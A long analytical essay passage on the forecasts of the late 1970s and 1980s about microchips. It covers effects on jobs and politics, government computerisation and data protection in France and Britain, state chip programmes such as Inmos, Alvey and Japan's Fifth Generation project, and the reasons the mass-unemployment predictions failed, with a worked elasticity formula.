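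It is disputed whether France's 35-hour week created jobs. Official statisticians credited it with about 350,000 between 1998 and 2002, but the government had also cut payroll taxes for firms that took part. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer compared the rest of France with Alsace and Moselle, where employers could count two extra local holidays towards the reduction. Hours fell less in Alsace and Moselle, but employment did no worse, which suggests that cutting hours did not itself create many jobs. The 1982 cut from 40 to 39 hours may even have destroyed some. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people working 40 hours before that cut were two to four percentage points more likely to lose their jobs than similar people already on shorter hours, probably because the law made each hour of their labour more expensive.

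### Why people took the money

American output per hour more than doubled between 1979 and the mid-2020s. An average worker could therefore have produced as much as in 1979 while working less than half the hours, under 915 a year. Working hours hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain went into more output.

Higher hourly pay can lead people to work either less or more. Suppose someone's pay rises from £10 to £20 an hour. They can now earn their old weekly £400 in 20 hours, so they can afford to work less. But each hour off now costs them £20, which makes it more tempting to keep working. Before the 1940s, American workers took part of each gain as free time. Leontief thought they would have continued to do so if real wages had risen even faster. Wages for many Americans then rose more slowly than productivity.

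Few employees can choose their hours freely. Employers pay some costs per person, such as training and, in the United States, health insurance, so one person working 40 hours costs them less than two working 20. Europeans took more of their gains as holidays partly because unions and governments negotiated for everyone at once. In 1984 West German metalworkers went on strike for about seven weeks to demand a 35-hour week, arguing that shorter hours would protect jobs from automation. They won 38.5 hours at first and reached 35 in 1995.

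People also kept finding things to buy. The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt, whom Granter follows, argues that American businesses in the 1920s deliberately promoted consumption because they feared that satisfied workers would prefer free time. Advertising may have had some effect, but much of the extra income has gone to bigger homes, health care and education, which people wanted for other reasons too.

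The work ethic survived as well. In *Second thoughts on work*, Levitan and Johnson (1982) were already disputing predictions that it would collapse. In the 2015 British Social Attitudes survey, about six in ten people said they would enjoy having a paid job even if they did not need the money.

### Did the upheaval come later, through voting?

A pessimist could argue that the anger was real but took thirty years to affect how people voted. Several research groups have tested whether people exposed to automation became more likely to vote for populists.

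Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 West European countries between 1999 and 2015, and found that people more exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right, typically by a few percentage points. The link remained after they allowed for attitudes to immigration and the effects of trade. Because automation might already have pushed people out of exposed jobs, the researchers estimated which jobs someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. A poorly educated man from a car-making region therefore counts as exposed even if he now drives a taxi.

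In the United States, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) compared local labour markets and found that the Republican vote rose more between 2012 and 2016 where industry had installed more robots. They calculated that without the increase in robots in the years before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency. Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, and the three together by about 78,000 votes. Almost anything that shifted a few votes could have decided the result, including the imports from China that other economists have linked to the same swing.

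Thomas Kurer (2020) followed the same people over many years in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Support for the populist right grew among routine workers who still had jobs but felt their standing in society slipping. Those who became unemployed were more likely to stop voting, which resembles the quiet of Marienthal and Sunderland. The voters who shifted were therefore mostly not the mass unemployed of the 1979 forecasts.

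Office computers may have had the opposite political effect from factory robots. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) matched British voters from 1997 to 2017 with their industries' investment in computers and software. Employees with at least a moderate education benefited from this investment, and as a result became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or the governing party. Since far more people work with computers than alongside robots, studies of robots alone probably exaggerate how much the microchip unsettled politics.

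Automation therefore probably helped populist parties, as did trade, immigration, the financial crisis of 2008 and distrust of established parties. This is weak evidence that the forecasters of 1978 to 1985 were right. Most of the robots in these studies arrived after 1990, and nobody in the earlier debate had predicted that people in work would vote for the radical right because they feared losing their place in society. Leontief's phrase "social tensions" is broad enough to cover such voting, but it fits the miners' strike or the poll tax riot of 1990 equally well.

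## Did computers make governments stronger or weaker?

Computers made governments better at collecting taxes, paying benefits and watching people. They did little to help ministers steer the computer industry, and European governments came to depend on a few American firms for much of their software and computing. Nora and Minc foresaw much of this, although they worried about IBM rather than the firms that later became dominant.

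### Central control or planned decentralisation

Nora and Minc thought computers could suit almost any kind of government. The large machines of the 1960s had favoured headquarters, because nobody else could afford one. Small computers and networks let managers choose whether to centralise. A bank could let each branch keep its own accounts, or keep them all centrally and let staff consult them from any counter.

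They described two futures for the French state. In the one they called "Tout-Etat", or total state control, officials would give every person, company and plot of land a single identifier and use it in every government file. Permanent links between the files would let an official call up everything the state knew about someone almost at once. In the other, ministers would help local councils, associations and outlying offices get their own computers and data, and would gradually hand tasks over to them.

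Nora and Minc did not predict whether computers would make governments stronger or weaker. They thought that nobody in France would dare argue for total control, but that "innumerable pressures lead naturally to it" because technicians wanted rational systems and most citizens wanted equal treatment.

Nora and Minc also doubted that total control would work. Some Soviet economists hoped that computer networks would cure the waste and rigidity of central planning, a hope Nora and Minc called "a myth". They argued that a state has no single will, because its many offices make decisions that cancel one another out or pile up on the desk of whoever is in charge. Planners who suppress prices and complaints also lose the information they need to plan.

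Events in the Soviet Union supported Nora and Minc's view, because rivalry between ministries was the kind of obstacle they had described. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national planning network in the early 1960s, but the leadership refused to fund it fully. Ministries built their own computer centres, many of which could not exchange data. Central planning ended with the Soviet state in 1991, but this doesn't prove that a complete network would have failed, since nobody built one.

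France did decentralise from 1982, when a Socialist government began transferring powers over planning, schools and social assistance to elected local councils. But the government was keeping an election promise and would probably have decentralised without computers.

### Departments that computerised separately

Nora and Minc predicted more definitely that if each department kept buying computers as it pleased, the machines would shape the administration "for the next twenty years" without anyone having planned the result.

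By 1978, public bodies were already computerising with little coordination. Hospitals had computerised their bills without consulting Social Security. Social Security's three branches had separate systems, and staff in one branch had to retrieve by hand the data that another branch's computer had produced. The tax and land development offices were each building a data bank of the country's land. Large systems also took years to build. The customs system was first used nine years after it was designed, and every large system running in 1978 dated from the 1960s. A department that had invested so much in its system would resist any merger that made it redundant.

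The warning proved correct, and the problem lasted more than twenty years. The French police and gendarmerie kept separate databases of criminal cases until the early 2010s. One directorate calculated income tax and another collected it, each with its own computer system, until the government merged the two directorates in 2008. In 2007 the government began work on a single payroll system for about 2.5 million state employees, but abandoned it in 2014 after spending almost €350 million.

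British officials had similar trouble. In the early 1980s the social security department planned to deal with each claimant as a "whole person", but it built separate systems for different benefits, and the programme cost more than twice the first estimate. In 2013 the government began replacing six benefits with one, Universal Credit. It had planned to finish moving existing claimants by 2017 but was still moving them in 2025.

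Computers were only one reason for this. French tax officials went on strike in 2000 to stop an earlier attempt at the merger, and different benefits have different rules whatever machine calculates them. But old systems made reorganisation slower and more expensive, as Nora and Minc had expected. They wanted a small unit under the prime minister to coordinate departments without giving them orders. France set up an interdepartmental directorate for its computer systems in 2011, 33 years after their report.

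### Data protection and the single identifier

France had begun to restrict the single identifier before Nora and Minc delivered their report. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed the Safari project, which would have let officials link government files through each person's national registration number. After a public outcry, the prime minister stopped ministries from linking their files, and a commission drafted a law. Parliament passed the law on 6 January 1978, two weeks before Nora and Minc finished their report. It required officials to consult the CNIL, a new independent commission, before creating a file on people, and to obtain a special decree before using the registration number in it.

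Britain acted later and for a more commercial reason. An official committee proposed a strong data protection authority in 1978, but Parliament did not pass a data protection law until 1984, when ministers feared that other European countries might stop sending data to Britain without one. The act gave people the right to see computer records about themselves, with exceptions for national security and some police and tax records.

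These laws slowed the linking of files but did not stop it. French tax officials could use the registration number from 1999. Since 2004 the French government has been able to create police files against the CNIL's advice, as long as it publishes the advice. In Britain, Parliament voted in 2006 for identity cards and a national register, but a new government abolished both and destroyed the register in 2011.

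A common number also mattered less than people had feared, because officials can match records by name, date of birth, address or telephone number. Sweden has given every resident a single number since 1947. Nora and Minc observed that it had the best-referenced files of any country and ran little risk of becoming a police state. They also noted that the Gestapo had operated in occupied France without linked computer files. They concluded that rival political forces protected liberty better than any limit on technology. Their case has since been strengthened by China, where each citizen also has a single number and the police use it alongside cameras and telephone records to track dissidents, who have no independent court to protect them.

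### Surveillance, taxes and benefits

Nora and Minc were too confident that a democratic society would notice excessive surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that the British agency GCHQ was copying huge amounts of traffic from undersea cables and that the American National Security Agency was obtaining data from internet companies. Few members of Parliament or Congress had known how much was being collected. France in 2015 and Britain in 2016 then passed laws that authorised much of this kind of surveillance and added some supervision.

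The agencies did not need a single identifier or a central government file, because people had given telephone and internet companies a far more detailed record of their lives than any ministry held. Nora and Minc had considered powerful networks and government files, but did not foresee that the state would watch citizens mainly through private companies.

They also argued that better records could be good for democracy, because fraud and privilege thrive on secrecy. Tax offices have since become much better at checking what people report. In 2022, French tax officials announced that software developed with Google's help had found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs of nine départements, which brought in about €10 million in tax.

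The clearest British example is the pandemic wage scheme, which the government announced on 20 March 2020 and opened to employers' claims on 20 April. It paid most of the wages of employees who had no work to do, and eventually supported 11.7 million jobs at a cost of about £70 billion. Officials could check claims quickly because employers had been sending the tax office details of each worker's pay, every payday, since 2013. In 1978, when clerks still processed most income tax on paper, such a scheme would have taken far longer to set up. The records also limited whom the government could help. Many people who had recently become self-employed got nothing, partly because the tax office had no return from them to check.

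The same records made the state easier to damage. Nora and Minc had warned that a fault in one "nerve centre" could paralyse a huge organisation. In 2007 the British tax office lost two discs holding the child benefit records of 25 million people. In 2017 a computer virus disrupted at least 80 English hospital trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments.

### IBM, satellites and American data banks

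France depended heavily on American machines in 1978. According to Nora and Minc, American companies had supplied 83.5 per cent of the computers in use in France in 1975, 75 per cent in West Germany, 60.5 per cent in Britain and 45 per cent in Japan. IBM alone had 60 to 70 per cent of the world market.

They thought networks had replaced the machines themselves as the main problem. IBM was preparing to launch satellites and carry other organisations' messages, and whoever ran the networks could decide which computers connected to them. IBM would then share in "the government of the planet", whether it wanted to or not. No European state could stand up to IBM alone, so they proposed an alliance of national telephone administrations, possibly with the American telephone company AT&T. The allies would impose common technical standards so that customers could connect any maker's equipment, and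 Europe would build and launch its own satellites.

Nora and Minc recognised a problem with this plan. They described standards as a "cage", and if a weaker French firm complied with them while IBM did not, the standards would hurt only the French firm.

IBM never became the power that Nora and Minc feared. Its satellite venture launched its first satellite in 1980, lost money and passed to MCI, another American company, in the mid-1980s. In 1981 IBM brought out a personal computer with a microprocessor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers copied the machine, and much of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. Cheap microprocessors had done much to weaken a company that Nora and Minc had written "cannot be seriously threatened". The American government had also broken up AT&T in 1984, so it was no longer available to IBM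 as an ally.

Satellites also mattered less than the forecasters expected. Optical fibres have carried transatlantic calls since 1988, and undersea cables now carry nearly all data between continents. Europe did launch its own satellites. The French-led Ariane rocket first flew in December 1979, and by the late 1980s it accounted for about half the world's commercial launches.

Nora and Minc's warning about data banks, the searchable stores of information that American firms were building, has held up much better. They argued that renting access to these was different from buying other foreign supplies, because whoever organises information also shapes what people know. A country that left its "collective memory" to American firms would accept "a form of cultural alienation". About nine in ten internet searches in Europe now go through Google. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about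 70 per cent of the European market for cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing power on someone else's machines.

This dependence affects governments directly. France chose Microsoft in 2019 to host a national collection of health records, which led to years of argument over whether American authorities could demand access to them. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court.

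Nora and Minc deserve only limited credit for predicting American dominance, because anyone who forecast no change would have predicted it too. They deserve more credit for foreseeing that control would move from those who made the machines to those who ran the services and held the data.

### Minitel and the internet

France followed much of Nora and Minc's advice on networks. In December 1978 the telephone administration opened Transpac, a national data network that used X.25, the common standard they favoured. The administration then began giving subscribers the Minitel, a small screen and keyboard, in place of the printed telephone directory. Users could look up numbers, book trains, check their bank accounts and exchange messages, many of them erotic. The administration charged for most services by the minute on the telephone bill and passed a large share of the money to the companies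 that provided them.

By the early 1990s France had about 6.5 million terminals, and no other country had so many ordinary people online. The state had also rebuilt the telephone network, which grew from about 7 million lines in the mid-1970s to more than 20 million a decade later. Planning worked in this case because the telephone administration was the only supplier, could order millions of terminals at once, and did not have to persuade foreign customers.

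But few other countries wanted Minitel, and it changed slowly. In 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that it might be holding back newer technology in France, and the service closed in 2012.

The internet let any manufacturer's machine join, as Nora and Minc had wanted from X.25, but it gave telephone administrations little control over what passed through it. Its American designers took one of their main ideas from Cyclades, a network Louis Pouzin had built at IRIA, a French state research institute. Cyclades routed each small packet of data separately, and the computers at either end put the message back together. The French government preferred Transpac and let funding for Cyclades run out at the end of the 1970s. Nora and Minc had recommended the telephone administration's laboratory, rather than IRIA, as the centre of French computer research.

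Although the network was open, American companies came to dominate the services that ran on it, and Europe depended on them. Since then, European governments have relied more on law than on technical standards. In 2023, for example, Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States without enough protection. Such fines can change how a company behaves, but they have not created a European rival.

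### British money for microchips

British ministers in 1978 wanted domestic firms to make chips and to use them. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), citing a *Guardian* report from that April, says James Callaghan was personally keen on the subject after watching *Now the Chips are Down*.

Published totals for Callaghan's spending varied widely. In a December headline, Computer Weekly (1978) put it at £100 million, a quarter of the figure Harman quoted. The official total in Hansard (1979), which excluded defence, was £150 million. It consisted of £70 million over five years for chip makers, £55 million to encourage other firms to use microprocessors, and £25 million for a new state-owned company, Inmos.

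The Conservatives had promised to do less of this. Sir Keith Joseph argued in 1978 that governments could not pick winners, and that winners did not need public money anyway, according to Keliher. He became industry secretary in 1979, yet the schemes for making and using chips were still running in July 1980, at about £55 million each (Hansard, 1980). In 1981 he had to announce £200 million in loan guarantees to rescue ICL, Britain's main computer maker. His junior minister, Kenneth Baker, told industry that "we automate or liquidate", according to *Governments and Microelectronics* (de Vos, 1983).

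The scheme for users paid consultants to study whether a firm could use microprocessors, and then paid up to a quarter of the cost of developing a product. By late 1980 firms had completed nearly 800 studies and were pursuing three-quarters of the projects, according to *Microelectronics and Government Policies* (Braun, Hoffman and Miles, 1982). Nearly half of British factories were using chips by the mid-1980s, up from very few in 1978. The scheme probably helped a little, but West German factories reached a similar level, and many British firms would have adopted chips without a grant because prices were falling.

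Inmos had the more ambitious aim of overtaking its competitors by going straight to a memory chip that held 64,000 bits, when the industry's standard chip held about 16,000. Iann Barron, one of its three founders, had just forecast with Ray Curnow that microelectronics might displace 16 per cent of British jobs. In *Inmos and the Transputer* he recalls that Richard Petritz, an American engineer, suggested the company to him on a flight to Texas. Barron did not want to leave Britain, and Petritz told him he could have part of the company there if he raised the money.

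The British state paid for Inmos, a company that at first worked mostly in Colorado. Braun and colleagues reproduce a comparison that lists 650 Inmos employees there and 150 in Britain. Inmos sold about 125,000 chips in 1981. Eurotechnique, its partly state-funded French counterpart, sold 2.5 million, but its products were simpler and used an American partner's designs. By then Japanese firms had most of the world market for the 64,000-bit chip.

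The government sold its 76 per cent share to the British company Thorn EMI in July 1984 for £95 million. The industry secretary, Norman Tebbit, called this a fair return on an investment of £65 million, according to Hansard (1984). A later minister put the profit at £29.6 million in Hansard (1992). Neither figure allows for the cost of borrowing the money. The yearly investments in Hansard (1984) were £8 million in 1979, £21 million in 1980, £20.5 million in 1981 and £15 million in 1983. At 12 per cent interest, roughly what the government paid on its debt, the cost by 1984 was

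8 × 1.12⁵ + 21 × 1.12⁴ + 20.5 × 1.12³ + 15 × 1.12 = about £93 million.

Taxpayers therefore roughly broke even on the shares, though Inmos had also received £4.1 million in grants. They did worse on the other companies the state had backed. Tebbit listed losses of £31 million on Nexos, which was supposed to make word processors and fax machines, and £75 million on the machine-tool maker Alfred Herbert.

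Inmos also failed to give Britain a lasting chip maker of its own. Opposition members asked Tebbit to keep a "golden share", which would have let the government block a foreign takeover. He refused, saying that the best security against a sale abroad was the company's success, as Hansard records. But Inmos had lost £13.8 million in 1983, according to Hansard (1984), and did not do well enough for Thorn EMI to keep it. In 1989 the French-Italian firm SGS-Thomson took control, and Thorn EMI kept 10 per cent of a new holding company, Tech Monitor reported.

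Inmos's best-known product was the transputer, a microprocessor built to work alongside many others. According to *The Inmos Saga* (McLean and Rowland, 1985), many of the company's American staff had long treated the British design centre that produced it as a joke. Researchers admired the transputer, but it never sold in large numbers.

A much cheaper policy may have done more for British chip design. From 1981 the government paid half the cost of a microcomputer for secondary schools, and later for primary schools, with a combined budget of about £9 million. Many schools bought the machine that Acorn, a small Cambridge company, made for a BBC television series. Acorn's engineers then designed the ARM processor, and later versions of it run nearly every smartphone. Ministers had not planned this, and ARM has had a Japanese owner since 2016.

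### Alvey and the Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The aim was a machine that could work out what its user wanted and then do it, as Thayer Watkins explains in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The researchers relied on logic programming, in which a person gives the computer facts and rules and it derives what follows. For example, it can conclude that Anna is Carla's grandmother if it is told that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Carla's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother. The researchers also designed special hardware to make many such deductions at once.

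The plan shocked the West, and researchers there quickly reoriented their work to match it, according to Gaines in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent machines. In Britain a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom proposed a joint programme for government, firms and universities. The government accepted it in April 1983, citing the industry's concern about foreign competition (Hansard, 1983).

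The Alvey programme had a five-year budget of £350 million, including £200 million from the state, for work on advanced chips, software methods, artificial intelligence and making computers easier to use. Keliher, who interviewed 61 people involved, found that the programme lacked clear objectives and that large defence and telecommunications companies steered it towards their own short-term interests. One software company's spokesman called part of it "the electronics mafia ripping off the public purse", though a senior government technologist flatly rejected this.

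Even Oakley, the programme's director, was disappointed. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he wrote that the programme had improved cooperation between firms and universities and created a pool of skilled people, but had produced few commercially successful products. He partly blamed high interest rates, which had discouraged British firms from investing in new products. The programme did not save ICL, which had taken part in it. In 1990 ICL's British owner, STC, sold 80 per cent of the company to Fujitsu, a leading member of the Japanese industry that Alvey was meant to help Britain resist.

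The Fifth Generation project did not lead to Japanese dominance either. It cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). It ended in 1992 having missed many of its goals, and the ministry offered its software free to anyone. One reason was that ordinary microprocessors had improved. Warren judged in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that commercial chips by then ran the project's kind of program at least as fast as some of its special machines.

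Nakamura and Shibuya objected in *Japan's technology policy* (1996) that the project was basic research for the whole world and had never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. If so, Western governments had misread it and spent hundreds of millions of pounds responding to a competitive threat that Japan had not intended. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, who was also sympathetic to the project, wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that its economic effect so far was "probably close to zero" but would probably be enormous in the long run. Three decades later, that prediction looks wrong, because most progress in artificial intelligence has come from systems that learn from examples instead of following rules that people write.

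| Programme | Public money | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British scheme for chip users, from 1978 | £25 million, soon raised to £55 million | Get manufacturers to use microprocessors | Use spread quickly, but mostly for other reasons |
| Inmos, 1978 to 1984 | £65 million in shares | A British maker of standard chips | Sold at about break-even; in foreign hands from 1989 |
| Alvey, 1983 to 1988 | £200 million | A competitive British computer industry | Skills and cooperation, few products |
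| Fifth Generation, 1982 to 1992 | ¥54 billion | Computers that reason | Trained researchers, almost no commercial use |

### Why forecasts about the state aged better than those about jobs

Most of these forecasts had no date, so the table also gives the direction of later events.

| Forecast | Verdict | Later direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nora and Minc: separate computer systems fix departments' structures for twenty years | Borne out | Still partly true |
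| Nora and Minc: computers will not rescue Soviet planning | Borne out | The system collapsed in 1991 |
| Nora and Minc: pressure builds towards a single identifier in every file | Untestable | Partly right, but linking files did not require one |
| Nora and Minc: IBM comes to control networks unless governments act | Untestable | Wrong about IBM |
| Nora and Minc: satellites become the centre of communications | Untestable | Wrong; cables carry most data |
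| Nora and Minc: American firms organise Europe's information | Untestable | Right |
| Western governments: Japan takes the lead in computing through the Fifth Generation | Wrong by 1992 | Still wrong |

Nora and Minc did well partly because they often predicted that something would stay as it was. Government departments were already rivals in 1978, and American companies already dominated computing. A forecast of five million unemployed required a large change within about fifteen years, so it could be wrong for many more reasons. Nora and Minc also gave few figures about the state that anyone could check.

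Nora and Minc also understood government better than they understood employment. Nora had spent three decades in and around the French administration and knew how a ministry protects its budget and its files. To forecast jobs, he and Minc had to know how millions of customers would respond to cheaper services, which nobody in the finance ministry could observe.

Some of their warnings may also have changed the outcome, and so could look wrong afterwards even if they were sound. French governments built a public data network and a European rocket partly because officials feared dependence on American companies, and Parliament restricted the national identifier because the public feared total control.

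Ministers' expectations about steering industry proved about as wrong as the forecasts of mass unemployment. Officials who supported Inmos or the Fifth Generation had to choose a technology and stay with it for years, while their competitors could change course within months. Governments did better where they were the main customer or supplier, as with French telephones and Minitel, but that advantage lasted only until users had alternatives.

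## Why did the forecasts go wrong, and who saw it at the time?

Most forecasts of mass unemployment failed because forecasters overestimated how many jobs firms would cut and how soon, and left out much of the work that would replace those jobs. They made seven main errors, and critics had pointed out nearly all of them by 1982.

### Seven errors

1. Treating exposure as displacement. German trade unions turned the Siemens estimate of what machines could do into two million lost clerical jobs, but office employment grew. Jenkins and Sherman found their own table of losses consistent with Barron and Curnow's 16 per cent, according to Zeman, although that figure was a potential loss before any rise in demand. Carolyn Hayman had already noticed in 1978 that saving a typist's time did not automatically remove a typist.

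2. Extending one firm's case to a whole industry. Besides Philips, ASTMS cited National Cash Register, an American till maker that cut its factory workforce from 37,000 to 18,000 between 1970 and 1975 as it switched to electronic tills. Both firms made products in which chips replaced mechanical parts, so they were a poor guide to the rest of the economy. The union leaders' forecast of five million unemployed was wrong on every date attributed to it. Zeman put this error first in his list of the pessimists' traps.

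3. Ignoring links between industries. Jenkins and Sherman estimated each industry separately and expected 17.1 million British jobs in 2003, about eight million too few. Customers who pay less for one product can spend more on others, and firms that buy machines create work for the people who make them. Zeman objected that all three of the numerical studies he examined left this out.

4. Leaving out new products. Jenkins and Sherman believed that microelectronics raised productivity without creating new goods or services. American computer manufacturers alone added about 244,000 jobs between 1974 and 1984. The Central Policy Review Staff had made this criticism in December 1978.

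5. Counting jobs that would never have existed. Carré and Le Moigne's four million extra unemployed in France included people whom banks and insurers would simply not have hired. Jenkins and Sherman calculated that 250,000 American word processors must eliminate between 750,000 and 1.5 million typing jobs, as if employers would otherwise have paid typists to produce every extra draft by hand. These are the jobs that Zeman called "fictitious".

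6. Assuming fast diffusion. Some experts expected 150,000 American robots by 1990, four times the actual number. Zeman warned that most firms would lag far behind the leaders.

7. Blaming technology for a recession. Jenkins and Sherman's figure for British jobs in 1983 was nearly right, but mainly because of high interest rates and a strong pound. Ernest Braun said in 1981 that microelectronics had not caused the unemployment of the time, and so did the economist Paul David.

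Several small errors can multiply into a very large one. Suppose machines could do 40 per cent of an industry's work, but firms have installed them for only half of that work by the forecast date. The machines then do 20 per cent of the work. If half of the time saved goes into better service, only 10 per cent of jobs are lost, and if growing sales restore half of those, the loss falls to 5 per cent. Each correction only halves the figure, but together they make a forecast of 40 per cent eight times too high.

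The second error alone could be just as large. *Socio-Economic Implications of New Information Technology* (Page, Lechleuthner and Hervey, 1984) repeated a report that General Electric would replace half of its 37,000 assembly workers by installing up to 1,000 robots. Each robot would have had to replace at least 18 people, but Hunt and Hunt estimated that a robot would replace two.

Slow adoption only delays job losses, which is why some forecasts about typists and bank tellers came true late. The other errors were about how many jobs disappear even after every firm has the machines.

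### Zeman's review of the debate

Zeman identified more of these errors than any other critic of the time. Canada had hardly any public debate about microchips and jobs in 1979, and its Department of Communications helped pay for his team's review of what people were saying elsewhere. The team searched databases of more than four million titles and abstracts, found nearly 400 relevant documents and selected 42 as fundamental. Most were only three to six months old, too recent to judge their influence by citations, so the team relied on interviews with experts instead.

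Zeman found that conclusions tended to follow the sponsors' interests. Studies for agencies responsible for industry mostly supported "business as usual", while studies for trade unions emphasised job losses. He ranked 41 of the documents by how optimistic they were. Trade unionists had written four of the five most pessimistic, and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little had written the most optimistic.

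The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Zeman ranked the Trades Union Congress third, although it had rejected the idea that microelectronics must cause any particular level of unemployment, so he may have judged some documents partly by who wrote them. A sponsor's interest also does not show that a conclusion is false. The industry ministries had as much reason to reassure people as the unions had to alarm them, and the ministries were closer to the truth about the number of jobs.

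Zeman also argued that a forecaster's starting assumptions mattered more than how sophisticated the calculations were. He took this idea from the political scientist William Ascher, who used the term "assumption drag" for the habit of relying on outdated assumptions. The later record supports him. Leontief and Duchin's elaborate model predicted the clerical share of employment less accurately than a simple forecast of no change would have, partly because it started from an inflated estimate of the labour that word processors would save.

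Zeman recommended presenting about four scenarios with explicit assumptions, rather than a single number, and using a small computer model to check that the assumptions were compatible. He thought even the model's results should serve only as rough, conditional answers.

### Paul David and weak demand

David, an economic historian at Stanford University, explained why the fear had spread when it did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, held a meeting on information technology in Paris in October 1981. David summarised the meeting and commented on a review by three economists of national commissions' reports on microelectronics and jobs. In *Microelectronics and the Macroeconomic Outlook* (1982), he described the economists' conclusion on whether chips had caused the unemployment of the 1970s as "not proven", a verdict Scottish juries could then return.

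David argued that people feared the microchip because demand was weak. Around 1960 parts of Europe had almost as much automation as the United States, according to a Swedish labour official he quotes. Americans worried that automation would cause unemployment, but Europeans, who had very little unemployment, did not. By 1981 central banks were keeping interest rates high to fight inflation, governments had stopped trying to hold unemployment down, and world trade was stagnant. David saw few signs that technology was changing faster than before.

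Comparing Britain with America is useful because the two countries had similar machines but different levels of unemployment. The link between unemployment and alarm about automation is less clear in the late 1970s, because unemployment in 1979 was slightly higher in America, where people were calm, than in Britain, where they were alarmed. But the American rate had fallen by almost three points since 1975, and people may respond more to the direction of unemployment than to its level.

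David thought displaced workers did have something to fear, and he told the three economists that they had gone too far in avoiding alarm. He cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics study, done for the automation commission, of factories in 17 American industries between 1947 and 1961. Factories where productivity rose tended to cut production workers' hours, especially when the economy was weak. This may not show up in figures for a whole industry. If one factory lays off 500 workers and a new one hires 500 in another state, employment in the industry does not change, but 500 people have lost their jobs.

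A recession also keeps people who lose their jobs to machines out of work for longer. Workers pay for retraining or moving largely from their savings, which unemployment uses up, and firms with shrinking profits train fewer people. Someone who lost a job to a machine in 1981 could therefore stay unemployed for years because of the recession. The seventh error was to blame technology for total unemployment, but in some individual cases both technology and the recession mattered.

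### Where the critics were wrong or vague

Zeman repeated two of the claims that misled the pessimists: that the chip was spreading far faster than any earlier technology, and that services had little room for more workers. Services employed about two-thirds of Canadian workers at the time and employ almost four-fifths now.

He was right that nobody knew the net effect on jobs, but this gave a minister little to plan with. He began by asking whether Canada would have 2.5 million unemployed by 1990, Jenkins and Sherman's figure scaled to the Canadian population, but offered no alternative number. A forecast of no change would have been close for 1990, since Canadian unemployment was about 7.5 per cent in 1979 and about 8 per cent in 1990, though it peaked much higher in between.

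David was vague about his own worries. He thought satellites and optical fibres might expose banks, insurers and other services to foreign competition and cause "profound dislocations", but gave no date and no number of jobs. Firms later moved call centres and programming to India, yet service employment kept growing in Britain and the United States. He also discussed whether firms would need less equipment and stock because of chips, which could weaken investment and so demand. He admitted that too much of this was conjecture. His best prediction was that the technology would spread more slowly than journalists expected, but he gave no rate that anyone could check.

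Some optimists accepted very high estimates of the number of jobs at risk but assumed that the workers would easily find other work. The 1979 Conservative pamphlet that called the threat to jobs a "non-problem" estimated that 40 per cent of private-sector clerical and administrative jobs were at risk, and up to two-thirds of those in the public sector, according to the text in Computer Weekly. Its author expected staff to move into evening and weekend service, nursing and street cleaning. In one heading he asked whether services would create more jobs than they lost, and he answered "probably".

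Thornton and Wheelock (1980), writing in the *International Journal of Social Economics*, complained that many forecasts, ranging from economic expansion to lasting mass unemployment, relied on limited analysis and ignored basic trends in the labour market. The optimists were closer on total employment, but few explained how much demand would have to grow for their forecasts to come true.

### When higher productivity costs jobs

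Whether an industry loses jobs when its workers become more productive depends largely on how customers respond to lower prices. Let Q be the industry's output and a the output of each worker, so the industry employs Q ÷ a people. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor A, where an A of 1.3 means each worker produces 30 per cent more.

If prices fall in proportion, the new price is the old one divided by A. If the price elasticity of demand is e, sales rise by a factor of Aᵉ. The industry now needs AᵉQ ÷ Aa workers, so employment changes by a factor of

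Aᵉ ÷ A = Aᵉ⁻¹.

When A is 1.3, the results are:

| Elasticity, e | Change in output | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −23% |
| 0.5 | +14% | −12% |
| 1 | +30% | none |
| 1.5 | +48% | +14% |
| 2 | +69% | +30% |

Barron and Curnow's method matches the first row because it left out any response from customers. Leontief and Duchin's treatment of final demand also matches that row. American television factories in the 1970s come close to the second row, since the growth in their output and productivity implies an elasticity of about 0.5. The true elasticity was probably higher, because imports took some of the sales.

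The formula also applies to customers' total spending on the product, which is price times quantity and so changes by the same factor as employment, Aᵉ ÷ A. With an elasticity of 0.5, the industry loses 12 per cent of its jobs and its customers have 12 per cent of their old spending on the product left to spend elsewhere. If they spend it on things that need as many workers per pound, total employment stays the same, though the new jobs may need other skills or be in another town. Forecasters who added up losses industry by industry did not count this spending.

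The result depends on several assumptions, the first being that prices fall as fast as productivity rises, which requires other costs to fall too. If labour is only 40 per cent of an industry's costs and the other costs do not change, a 30 per cent rise in output per worker cuts the price by only about 9 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by about 16 per cent and employment falls by 11 per cent, whereas the simple formula gave a gain of 14 per cent. The elasticity would have to be about 2.7 to prevent job losses in that industry, although its suppliers would gain orders.

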